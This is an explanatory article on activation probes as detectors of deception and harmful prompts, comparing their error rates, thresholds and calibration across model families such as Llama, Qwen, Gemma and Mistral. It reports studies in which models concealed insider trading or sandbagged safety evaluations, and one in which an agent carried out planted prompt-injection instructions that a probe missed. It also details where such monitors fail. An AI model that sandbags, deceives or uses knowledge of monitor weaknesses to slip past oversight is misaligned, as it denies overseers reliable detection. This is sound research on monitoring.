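# Why the errors of activation probes differ between language model families, and how detectors can be made consistent

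## What a probe outputs and how its errors are counted

An activation probe is a small classifier that turns a language model's internal numbers into a score. A high score suggests, for example, that the model is lying or that a user has asked it for help with a cyberattack. A detector is a probe with a score threshold for raising an alarm. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that probes take very little computation to run, because the language model computes its internal numbers anyway and the only extra work is the probe's own arithmetic. The paper's findings informed the misuse probes that Google DeepMind put into public versions of its Gemini models.

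The same probing method may miss more cases on one language model, such as Meta's Llama, and raise more false alarms on another, such as Alibaba's Qwen. A threshold chosen on one model may also be wrong for that model's successor. Describing these errors precisely requires a few definitions, most of which predate language models.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It looks up a list of numbers for each token. A series of layers then updates these lists, and each token's list takes in information from the tokens before it. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Its length, d, depends on the model's design. In Mistral-7B, a small open model, d is 4,096. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's activations.

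A thousand-token conversation yields a thousand activations at every layer, so whoever builds a probe has to decide which to use. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, use the final token's activation at one layer, because that token can draw on all the text before it. Kramár and colleagues use a layer from the middle of the model and, in their simplest design, average the scores of all the tokens. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt, so some of their other designs keep only the highest-scoring tokens. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage and deception, fits a separate probe at each of six depths, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model.

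Stating depth as a fraction makes it comparable across models with different numbers of layers. Differences in d are harder to handle, because a probe with 4,096 weights works only on a list of 4,096 numbers. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) applies one model's probes unchanged to its successor, but could not include the step from Google's Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 because d differs between them.

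### How a linear probe gets its weights

The standard probe is linear. Its score is

s = w·h + b

where h is the activation, w is a list of d weights and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each number in h by its weight, adds up the products and adds b. One can picture w as an arrow in a space of d dimensions; the score then measures how far the activation lies along the arrow.

To find w, a researcher runs labelled texts through the language model and records the activations, without changing the model. Two methods of choosing w from these activations are common.

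Logistic regression first converts the score into a probability, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so that a score of 0 means 50% and a score of 3 means 95%. It then searches for the w and b that minimise the average of

log(1 + e^(−y·s))

over the training texts, with y = +1 for a real case and y = −1 for a harmless one. A real case with a score of 3 contributes about 0.05 to the average; a real case with a score of −3 contributes about 3.05. Confident mistakes therefore dominate the search.

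The mean-shift method subtracts the average activation of the harmless cases from that of the real cases, without any search: w = μ₊ − μ₋. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) calls this mass-mean probing and proposes it because logistic regression can find a direction that differs from the property's own.

A toy case illustrates the argument. Suppose that activations contain two numbers, and that a true statement adds (1, 0) and a false one adds (−1, 0). Some unrelated feature, perhaps the topic, adds (f, f), with f anywhere between −1 and 1. The mean-shift method finds w = (2, 0), which is the truth direction, but its score still varies with f. Logistic regression tilts towards (1, −1), because there the two copies of f cancel and the classes separate perfectly. The tilted probe is clearly better on this data. But on a second model, where the unrelated feature adds (f, −f),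 that feature would shift the tilted probe's score twice as much as it would shift the score of a probe with w = (1, 0).

For new data that resemble the training data, Marks and Tegmark multiply the mean-shift direction by the inverse of the covariance matrix, a table of how the activations vary within each class. The corrected method is the same as linear discriminant analysis, which dates from 1936. In their tests on Llama 2 models, mean-shift probes were about as accurate as logistic regression, and interventions along the mean-shift directions changed the model's output more.

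Neither method gives the score a natural unit. If one model's activations contain larger numbers, or its two classes lie further apart, its mean-shift scores are larger too. Rescaling removes part of this difference. *Telling FIBS* divides by the typical size of the activations, while Shire and Kim standardise each of the d numbers by its mean and spread on the training texts. Even so, a score of 2.3 can mean different things on different models.

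### Model families, base models and post-training

A model family is a set of models from one developer that share an architecture and a training recipe. For example, *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (OLMo Team, 2025) describes one design at three sizes, with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training).

Every such model begins as a base model, pre-trained on a very large body of text to continue text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the next generation of the same family, covers the usual stages of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates worked answers. In preference tuning, it learns from pairs of better and worse answers, and in reinforcement learning, it is rewarded for answers that pass some check.

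Developers do not all apply training stages in the same order. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the intermediate versions that several of them have released. Apertus 1.5, an open Swiss model, goes through reinforcement learning, then preference tuning, then a final alignment stage. Three separate lines of models start from one 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model: one for explicit reasoning, one for conversation, and one trained with reinforcement learning without any supervised fine-tuning.

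Llama and Qwen models differ in many ways, including their architecture, pre-training text and post-training recipe. Researchers can vary the post-training alone by comparing branches of a single base model, such as those of Olmo 3.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

A detector flags an input when the input's score exceeds the threshold. The true-positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of real cases that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and specificity is one minus that share. The detector's operating point is its true-positive and false-positive rates at the threshold in use.

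The running example is an invented model A. On this model, the scores of harmless inputs follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation, or spread, 1. The scores of real cases are also normally distributed, with mean 3 and spread 1. If the threshold is 2.326, 1% of harmless inputs score above it, so the false-positive rate is 1%. This threshold is 0.674 below the mean of the real cases, so 75% of them score above it.

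These rates depend on what counts as one case. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works this out for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps. If a harmless task gives the detector n independent chances to raise a false alarm, each with probability p, the probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 5% and n is 10, that is about 40%. A comparison of two models can therefore be wrong if it uses a rate per message for one and a rate per task for the other.

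Overall error rates also don't show which kinds of input a detector gets wrong. Two detectors can have the same false-positive rate but raise false alarms for entirely different users. Kramár and colleagues count false alarms separately on ordinary short prompts, harmless prompts that resemble attacks, conversations of several turns, and long prompts. A detector's error profile is its whole pattern of misses and false alarms, both overall and by kind of input.

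One real detector with a threshold is the deception probe that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, presented in 2025. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained linear probes either on responses under contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive, or on responses in simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, where Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations. They set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of ordinary chat unrelated to deception. At that threshold, it caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

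That is an early result on one model, and the paper describes the performance as insufficient for a robust defence. It also reports that the probe sometimes fired at the topic of deception where there was no intent to deceive. The 1% false-positive rate applies to unrelated chat. Honest answers given during an insider-trading scenario are much harder to classify correctly, and the false-positive rate on them could be well above 1%. Later experiments, some of them cited in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), include conditions in which truth probes did worse than chance.

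Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic), a measure that needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen real case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 when they compared deceptive responses with honest ones. The receiver operating characteristic is a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold is lowered.

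When both sets of scores are normal, the area has a simple formula, which *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives:

AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₀² + σ₁²))

Here μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation of the real cases, μ₀ and σ₀ are those of the harmless ones, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For model A the formula gives Φ(3/√2), or 0.983, without using the value 2.326.

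### Three meanings of "consistent"

Suppose every score, harmless or real, is exactly 1 higher on model B than on model A, perhaps because B is an update of A and the probe is the old one. Whether the detector is consistent across the two models depends on which of three meanings of "consistent" we use.

One meaning is **the same ranking quality**, and in this sense the answer is yes. If every score rises by 1, every real case still outscores the same harmless cases as before, so the AUROC stays at 0.983. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves more generally that no strictly increasing transformation of the scores, such as shifting, stretching or compressing them, can change the AUROC.

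Another meaning is **the same error rates at the threshold**, and the detector fails badly by this standard. The harmless scores now have mean 1, so the old threshold of 2.326 is 1.326 above the mean. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 9.2%. The true-positive rate also rises, from 75% to about 95%, so someone who looked only at true positives would think the detector had improved. In practice, Shire and Kim found that a public model update raised a false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12% while the AUROC changed by less than 0.006.

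How much this matters depends on how rare real cases are. If they make up 1% of inputs, 10,000 inputs contain 100 of them.

| Per 10,000 inputs, 1% of them real | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real cases flagged | 75 | 95 |
| Harmless inputs flagged | 99 | 915 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 43% | 9% |

With the same probe and threshold, reviewers get 20 more correct alarms on model B than on model A, and more than 800 more false ones. A reviewer who worked with model A learned that about half of the alarms were real, but on model B more than nine in ten are false.

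Ignoring rarity is usually called the base-rate fallacy. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models predict misconduct before it happens, uses that term and reports its results for an assumed rate of 8%. At that rate, about 87% of the alarms on model A would be correct, compared with about 47% on model B. The detector on model B still does worse, but it looks much more usable.

The remaining meaning is **equally trustworthy probabilities**. Many detectors state a probability along with the alarm, and someone may act on it, for instance by sending cases above 90% to a human. Probability calibration is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the standard example, given in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), a classifier that attaches a confidence of 0.7 to ten verdicts is perfectly calibrated on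 those ten if seven are right.

For model A one can work out what a perfectly calibrated detector would state. At a score of s, the bell curve of the real cases is e^(3s − 4.5) times as high as that of the harmless ones. With 99 harmless inputs for every real one, the odds that the input is real are

e^(3s − 4.5) / 99

A score of 4 gives odds of about 18 to 1, or a probability of 95%. A score at the threshold gives about 11%, so the weakest alarms are much less reliable than the 43% average.

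A score of s on model B is only as strong evidence as a score of s − 1 was on model A. The true odds are therefore lower by a factor of e³, about 20, at every score, but the detector still outputs the probabilities that were correct for model A. It outputs 95% for an input with a score of 4, where the true probability is 48%, and 11% at the threshold, where the true probability is 0.6%.

Medical statisticians know this failure well. *Calibration*, a paper on predictive models in medicine, describes algorithms that distinguish well between patients who will have an event and those who won't, but overestimate everyone's risk.

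The usual summary of such errors is the expected calibration error. As Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set it out, one sorts the predictions into bins by stated probability, takes the gap between stated and observed in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of predictions in each bin. Their version compares confidence with accuracy. For a yes-or-no detector, *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes the version that fits:

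ECE = Σ (n_m / n) · |p_m − q_m|

where n_m is the number of inputs in bin m and n the total, p_m is the mean stated probability in the bin and q_m is the share of inputs in it that are real.

When real cases are rare, the expected calibration error can be small even for a badly calibrated detector. On model B, the detector's stated probability averages 4.9%, while the true rate is 1%. The detector overstates the probability in every bin, so the expected calibration error equals the difference, about 0.04, even though the detector's odds are wrong by a factor of 20. Most inputs are obviously innocent and get probabilities near zero even with this error, so they dominate the average and hide the larger errors on the few inputs that matter.

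A detector that output 1% for every input would have an even lower error, zero, but would be useless. Lane makes the same point about a classifier that always outputs 50% on evenly split data. One remedy is to also report the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0). This score also improves when a classifier tells cases apart better.

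A probe can be miscalibrated even on the model it was trained on. Shire and Kim train each probe on 2,000 harmful and 2,000 benign prompts, and an even split like this is a natural choice. Logistic regression on such a set learns odds that assume half of all inputs are harmful. For model A, those odds would be e^(3s − 4.5), without the division by 99. If only 1% of inputs in deployment are harmful, the odds are 99 times too high. One should therefore check that the training and deployment mixes match before attributing poor calibration to the model family.

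Experiments with actual probes also show that better ranking can come with worse calibration. When Bao and colleagues added worked examples to the prompt, their logistic-regression probe became more accurate on two question-answering datasets, but its calibration got worse; they suspect overconfidence. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) tests monitors on a language model's hidden states. The combination of inputs with the highest AUROC also had the highest expected calibration error, 0.171, compared with 0.091 for a simpler baseline that used the model's output uncertainty.

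### When the spread changes

Raising the threshold for model B by 1, to 3.326, restores the old rates of 1% and 75%, and subtracting 1 from b also corrects the probabilities. A change in spread is harder to correct.

On model C, the means stay at 0 and 3, but both spreads grow from 1 to 1.5. The two curves overlap more, so even the ranking gets worse, and the AUROC falls to 0.921. On model D, the means are again 0 and 3, but the spread of the harmless scores grows to 1.3 and the spread of the real cases shrinks to about 0.56. Model D has the same AUROC as model A because AUROC depends on the spreads only through the sum of their squares, which is still 2.

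| Model | Harmless scores: mean, spread | Real cases: mean, spread | AUROC | False positives at 2.326 | True positives at 2.326 | True positives with a new 1% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 0.983 | 1.0% | 75% | 75% |
| B | 1, 1 | 4, 1 | 0.983 | 9.2% | 95% | 75% |
| C | 0, 1.5 | 3, 1.5 | 0.921 | 6.0% | 67% | 37% |
| D | 0, 1.3 | 3, 0.56 | 0.983 | 3.7% | 89% | 48% |

On model D, a new threshold brings the false-positive rate back to 1%, but the detector then catches 48% of real cases, compared with 75% on model A (last column). Detectors with equal AUROCs can therefore perform differently at the low false-positive rates that deployment requires.

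*Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018) notes that the ROC curve from two normal distributions is concave, meaning that it bends the same way throughout, only when their spreads are equal. When the spreads differ, a higher score is not always stronger evidence for a real case. On model D, the evidence for a real case is strongest at a score of about 3.7. A score above about 5.5 is more typical of a harmless input, because only the harmless curve reaches that far.

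Real scores need not be normally distributed, and the gap between the AUROC and the true positive rate can be wider than any in the table. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour in agents, tests a probe for falsified reports that has an AUROC of 0.979. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, that AUROC would give about 71% true positives at 1% false positives. The probe caught 18.9% at that limit and 56.8% at 2%. Part of the shortfall may arise because false positives are counted per turn and true positives per whole task, but the threefold rise suggests that many real cases score just below the 1% threshold.

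Gao gives a starker example, in which a Qwen2.5-7B agent read tool results containing planted malicious instructions. The probe's AUROC over individual attempts was 0.922. Each case was a batch of ten attempts at one task. With the threshold set for false alarms on 5% of cases, the probe detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the planted instruction. Gao had planned for at least 40 such cases, and so classes the test as too small to be conclusive.

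## What happens when the same recipe is refitted on different models

Refitting a probe means training it afresh on the model it will monitor. This rules out the simplest cause of disagreement, which is that the probe's weights were trained on another model. If two refitted probes still make different errors, the cause may be the models, the texts, some detail of the recipe, or chance.

Comparing detectors' errors requires both their true-positive and false-positive rates, which few studies report. Where both are reported, the rates usually differ by only a few percentage points between probes on similarly sized models from different families. Changing the dataset or prompt format tends to shift the rates much more.

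### Harmful prompts on five families

Shire and Kim found the clearest near-agreement in the measurements they made before any model update. They applied one recipe to six base models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using Aegis 2.0, an Nvidia dataset of safe and unsafe prompts. They averaged the activations over each prompt's tokens, fitted a logistic regression, and chose the layer by AUROC on held-out prompts. They then set a separate threshold on each model so that 1% of harmless prompts would reach it.

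| Base model | AUROC | Harmful prompts caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.916 | 42.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.920 | 41.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.917 | 41.1% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 0.917 | 39.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.917 | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.909 | 37.1% |

The largest gap in the last column, 4.9 points between Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 harmful prompts in the test, a rate near 40% has a standard error of about 1.1 points. The threshold adds noise because it depends on the highest-scoring 1% of 3,000 harmless prompts, or about 30 prompts. If the scores follow normal curves with equal spread, this noise has a standard error of roughly 2.5 points. Combining both sources, the difference between two independent samples would have a standard error of nearly 4 points.

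However, all six models received the same prompts, so they share some of this noise. Comparing the results prompt by prompt might show that the gap between Llama and Qwen is real. It would also show whether the probes miss the same prompts, which can't be determined from the totals.

A smaller comparison on the same dataset gives a similar result. *LLM Guardrails Probing*, a set of probes released with a results page, covers Gemma and Qwen base models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The probes' AUROCs on English prompts range from 0.877 to 0.893. Two runs on the same Qwen3 base model, with different layers selected, differ by 0.011, so the choice of layer on a single model matters almost as much as the full range of 0.016 across the models.

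Probes can agree in this way and still perform poorly. At a 1% false positive rate, every probe in the table misses more than half of the harmful prompts. This shared weakness may come from the dataset, for instance from noisy labels.

### Lies and honest answers on three families

Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, trained truth probes on the assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. A truth probe separates true statements from false ones, so it can serve as a lie detector by flagging answers that look false. The data were about 6,200 short statements from Wikipedia, half of them altered to be false. Berger recorded the outputs of individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that carry information between tokens, and built the final classifier from the ten heads that best predicted truth.

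Berger then tested the probes on 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie, and an answer that was misleading but not false. One version of the experiment used bare statements in training and testing, and another placed each statement after a question in a short dialogue.

| Model | Accuracy on held-out statements (bare) | Lies flagged (bare) | Honest answers flagged (bare) | Lies flagged (dialogue) | Honest answers flagged (dialogue) |
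|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 84% | 23% | 84% | 7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73% | 84% | 18% | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% | 79% | 28% | 65% | 19% |

Llama's truth probe is 17 points more accurate than Gemma's on the held-out statements (first column), but it has no lead on the 97 questions. Chance can't explain the 17-point gap, because there are about 1,240 statements and each accuracy has a margin of error of two or three points. On the questions, with the same bare-statement probes, the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed is 80% for Llama and 83% for Gemma. Berger wrote many of the answers to these questions by hand, and they may differ from the altered Wikipedia sentences in ways that help one probe and hurt the other, though the paper doesn't test this.

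With 97 items, a rate near 80% has a margin of error of about eight points. In the bare condition, none of the differences between the three models clearly exceeds sampling error. Mistral stands out in the dialogue condition, where its probe detects lies at a rate 19 points lower than Llama's, a difference of about three standard errors, and raises more false alarms.

Mistral's errors also differ in kind, which a single accuracy figure per model would hide. Its dialogue probe flagged 82% of the misleading answers but only 65% of the outright lies. The probes on Llama and Gemma flagged 74% and 64% of the misleading answers, respectively, and, as expected, a higher share of the outright lies.

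### Medical answers on four models

*Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) tested whether probes can spot wrong medical answers. It paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, a collection of US medical licensing questions, with its correct answer and a wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical notes and internet slang.

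The researchers then asked each of four models whether the answer was medically correct and recorded the activation at the end of the question. They fitted a logistic regression on the textbook versions of 400 questions and tested it on 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to the other 100 questions.

The paper reports accuracy at two cutoffs. The first is fixed at 0.5, so the detector flags an answer when the probe assigns it a probability of being correct below 0.5. The second is tuned to maximise Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. When there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers, this cutoff also maximises accuracy.

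Mishra and colleagues report accuracy and F1 but not error rates, which can be calculated from those two measures. F1 is twice the number of correct answers accepted, divided by the sum of all answers accepted and all correct answers. On Gemma-2-2B, an accuracy of 0.640 and an F1 of 0.625 imply that the probe accepts 60% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. As an error detector, it therefore flags 68% of the wrong answers and 40% of the correct ones. The same arithmetic gives the other rates.

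| Model | AUROC (95% interval) | Accuracy at 0.5 | Wrong / correct answers flagged at 0.5 | Tuned cutoff | Accuracy when tuned | Wrong / correct answers flagged when tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.733 (0.67–0.79) | 64.0% | 68% / 40% | 0.98 | 68.5% | 94% / 57% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.768 (0.71–0.83) | 69.5% | 73% / 34% | 0.79 | 71.5% | 87% / 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.795 (0.74–0.85) | 73.5% | 79% / 32% | 0.90 | 76.5% | 89% / 36% |
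| Llama-3-8B | 0.802 (0.74–0.86) | 74.0% | 74% / 26% | 0.64 | 76.5% | 81% / 28% |

The AUROC intervals all overlap, and even the gap between the first and last rows is only about one and a half standard errors. The order matches model size exactly, so if a larger test confirmed the gap, the cause could still be size rather than family. The two models closest in size, Qwen and Llama, are nearly tied on AUROC and accuracy.

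Tuning the cutoff lets the detectors classify between four and nine more answers out of 200 correctly, but this estimate is optimistic because Mishra and colleagues chose the cutoff on the test answers themselves. Tuning also widens the spread in the four detectors' false-positive rates. They flag between 26% and 40% of the correct answers at a cutoff of 0.5, and between 28% and 57% after tuning. Youden's J weights the two error rates equally, so a detector that flags nearly everything gets the same score as a cautious one if their error rates have the same total. Comparing model families requires a fixed false-positive rate, as in Shire and Kim's experiments.

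Text length is also a shortcut in the data, because Claude tended to write the correct answers slightly longer. A classifier that only counts words reaches AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.77 on the rewritten texts. Some of the similarity between the models may come from length, which a probe could detect in any of them.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

The medical probes' probabilities are much too extreme. On the textbook answers, the expected calibration error is 0.268 for Gemma-2, 0.224 for Gemma-3, 0.194 for Qwen and 0.199 for Llama. These errors differ between models almost entirely because accuracy differs.

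If a probe is overconfident in every bin, its calibration error equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Adding each model's accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 to its calibration error gives average confidences of 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 0.94, so the four probes are about equally confident but differ in accuracy. Their confidence is probably high because each probe has between 2,304 and 4,096 weights and only 800 training texts. With that many weights, a probe can separate the training texts almost perfectly, and logistic regression can then reduce its training loss by making the scores more extreme.

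Two standard methods correct such probabilities without retraining the probe. Both need labelled texts that played no part in its training.

Platt scaling passes the score s through a new logistic curve:

p = σ(a·s + c)

Platt scaling fits a and c by minimising the logistic loss on the extra texts. An a below 1 pulls the probabilities towards 0.5, and c moves them all up or down. Mishra and colleagues describe their version as having one parameter. On one statistics question, the Llama probe gave the wrong answer a probability of 1.000 and the correct answer 0.003. Platt scaling changed these to 0.795 and 0.249. The probabilities became less extreme, but the wrong answer still ranked first because an increasing function preserves the order of the scores.

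Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the score rises. The method sorts the extra texts by score. Wherever a higher-scoring group contains a smaller share of positive cases than the group below it, the method merges the two and uses their combined share as the probability for both. Six texts with outcomes 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, in order of increasing score, would get the probabilities 0, 0, ½, ½, 1, 1. With few texts, as in this example, the method assigns probabilities of 0 and 1 that the data don't justify.

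Averaged over the four models and four writing styles, the raw calibration error was 0.341 on the half of the held-out answers reserved for the final test. Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135 and isotonic regression to 0.234. The researchers suspect that isotonic regression overfitted the small sample. Gemma-2 on textbook prose, at 0.048, was the only combination of model and style to fall below 0.05, the usual limit for good calibration. The researchers give all other corrected figures only as averages over the models, so it is unknown whether the correction helped one family more than another.

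That limit is very strict for such a small test. A perfectly calibrated probe that made 100 predictions, spread evenly over ten bins, would have an expected calibration error of about 0.10 by chance alone, or somewhat less if the predictions fell mostly into a few bins. The average on textbook prose after Platt scaling was 0.086, which may be about as low as a probe can score on this test.

Writing style affected the raw calibration more than the choice of model. The four models' averages across styles ranged from about 0.28 to 0.31, while the style averages across models ranged from 0.22 for textbook prose to 0.34 for clinical notes. The best cutoff varied even more. For the Llama probe, it was 0.04 on slang, 0.64 on textbook prose and 1.00 on clinical notes.

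### Probes that estimate a judge's reliability

A judge model reads two answers to the same question and decides which is better. In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained probes to estimate the probability that the judge's verdict is right. They fitted each probe to the judge's last activation by minimising the Brier score. They compared the probes' estimates with the judge's stated confidence and with the share of ten repeated runs that gave the most common verdict.

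They report the largest gains on Llama judges. The expected calibration errors on human preference data show where the gains come from.

| Judge | Stated confidence | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.166 | 0.143 | 0.093 |
| Llama 70B | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |

On Llama 70B, the probe's error is about a fifth of the majority vote's. On Qwen, the probe is slightly worse than the vote, mostly because voting already worked well on that model. The probe's own error on Qwen lies between its errors on the two Llama judges. This is also true on questions with an objectively right answer, where the probe's error is 0.075 for Llama 8B, 0.028 for Qwen and 0.025 for Llama 70B. The larger gain over voting on Llama is therefore weak evidence of how well a probe can read a Llama model.

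Radharapu and colleagues also prompted the model families differently. They had the Llama judges name the better answer and the Qwen judges give each answer a numerical score. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B, from a third family, chose from a five-point scale, and its probe had the highest calibration error on both kinds of data, at 0.119 and 0.171. The cause could be the model or the scale, but it probably isn't sampling error, since the results hardly varied across three splits of the data.

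On RewardBench, an easier set of comparisons that the probes had not been trained on, all three judges in the table stated confidence in words that was better calibrated than the probe's estimates. Qwen's calibration error was 0.027 for stated confidence and 0.106 for the probe. The probes had learned to give cautious estimates, which made them underconfident on easy questions. The paper reports no true-positive or false-positive rates, so we can't tell how many wrong verdicts an alarm would catch for each model family.

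### Deception probes compared by accuracy and AUROC

Three more studies compare deception probes on several models, mainly by accuracy or AUROC. Neither measure shows whether a weaker probe misses more deception or raises more false alarms.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) had six models write arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, then trained a probe on each model's final-token activations to tell the two kinds apart. The abstract mentions Llama and Qwen models, but the methods section lists only the Qwen2.5 family: four ordinary models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two DeepSeek versions with extra training for reasoning.

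Within this one family, accuracy ranges from chance at 1.5 billion parameters to about 80% for the ordinary 7- and 14-billion-parameter models and about 90% for the larger reasoning model. That range is wider than any difference between families in the studies above. But each probe classified arguments that its own model had written, and the small models wrote worse ones. Boxo and colleagues report that 66.5% of the smallest Qwen's responses counted as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest. They filtered out unsuitable arguments, but low accuracy could still reflect poor deception as much as a weak signal in the activations.

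Giving every model the same text avoids this problem. *A deception probe result changed when I averaged different*, a post on the forum LessWrong, follows up such a test on three Llama and two Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The text came from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.3-70B and covered role-play, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). The probes' mean AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on, but 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, in 30 tests on a different dataset.

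Probes trained on role-play and tested on sandbagging tended to rank examples in the wrong order on all five models, so they would have misled users in the same direction on each. The AUROCs were 0.157, 0.205 and 0.221 on the Llama models and 0.186 and 0.273 on the Gemma models. The standard errors were at most 0.016, so some of these differences exceed sampling error, but the ranges for the two families overlap.

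On Llama-3.2-3B, the follow-up raised the AUROC from 0.221 to 0.577 just by averaging activations over only the last four tokens of each response, in both training and testing. That increase is three times the range across the five models. Even the higher figure is weak evidence that the probe had detected deception, because the source of a question predicts the label in the sandbagging data with an AUROC of 0.946, and the probes may have used the source.

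*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), an ACL workshop paper, covers only one model family, Gemma 3, in sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters. On clean test data, the AUROC was at least 0.998, which leaves almost no room for differences between models. When the style of the text changed, the probes' performance collapsed, and larger models appeared to do worse. Kumar, who submitted the paper, attributes this to narrow training data. After training on several styles, probes on the 4- and 27-billion-parameter models both reached an AUROC of about 0.98 on new styles, and the apparent effect of model size disappeared.

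### Family against dataset

Two of the studies cross several models with several datasets, so one can compare the two influences directly.

Mishra and colleagues ran their MedQA probes, without retraining, on two other collections of medical questions. The mean AUROC fell from 0.78 on MedQA to 0.65 on the medical part of MMLU, a general knowledge test, and to 0.56 on MedMCQA, which comes from Indian entrance exams. In an analysis of variance of the twelve AUROCs (four models on three collections), the question collection accounts for about 84% of the variation and the model for 14%. The 14% includes any effect of model size as well as family, and four models are too few to separate the two. A comparison of lie detection on 31 models is better suited to separating them.

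These probes had been trained on only one of the three collections, so the 84% partly measures how badly they transfer. Shire and Kim's experiments don't have this limitation, because they trained new probes for a second dataset of harmful and harmless prompts, WildGuardMix. At a 1% false positive rate, the share of harmful prompts caught rose from 39.6% on the first dataset to 71.3% on WildGuardMix for Mistral, and from 42.0% to 69.6% for Llama-3. Changing the dataset raised the share by about 30 points on each model. The two models differed by about two points on each dataset, with Llama-3 ahead on the first and Mistral ahead on the second.

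The language of the prompts can matter as much. *LLM Guardrails Probing* also tested its English-trained probes on a Russian version of Aegis. It reports macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for safe and unsafe prompts. Every base-model probe scored about 0.80 on English prompts. On Russian prompts, the Gemma probes scored between 0.40 and 0.70, and the Qwen probes scored 0.40 and 0.44. The Gemma-2 probe's macro-F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.46, but the area under its precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold, fell only from 0.93 to 0.89. The probe therefore ranked Russian prompts almost as well as English ones, but its cutoff no longer separated safe prompts from unsafe ones well.

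Some differences between models remain even when the dataset is the same. Shire and Kim's later probes, also trained on WildGuardMix, caught between 73% and 77% of harmful prompts on the assistant versions of Phi-3, Mistral, Qwen2 and Llama-3. On intermediate versions of OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, they caught 82% or 83%. The test set had 4,000 harmful prompts, so the gap is much larger than sampling error would produce. Tülu 3 starts from Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 from its own base model, so a shared family can't explain their similar results. The use of a chat format is also an unlikely explanation, because all of these models received the prompts in their own chat formats. Post-training may explain the results, since the Allen Institute for AI post-trained both OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, and a probe on the OLMo 2 base model, which received plain text, caught only 71%.

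## Labels, prompts and test sizes that make models look different

Some of the gap between two models' probes can come from the test. The two models may have different labels or receive different text, and the test may be too small to measure a rare error.

### Labels fixed by the input and labels fixed by behaviour

Some labels depend only on the text. A request for help with a cyberattack is harmful whichever model processes it. The medical answers in Mishra and colleagues' study are also right or wrong regardless of the model. With such labels, every model has the same test set and the same share of real cases, so researchers can compare the probes item by item.

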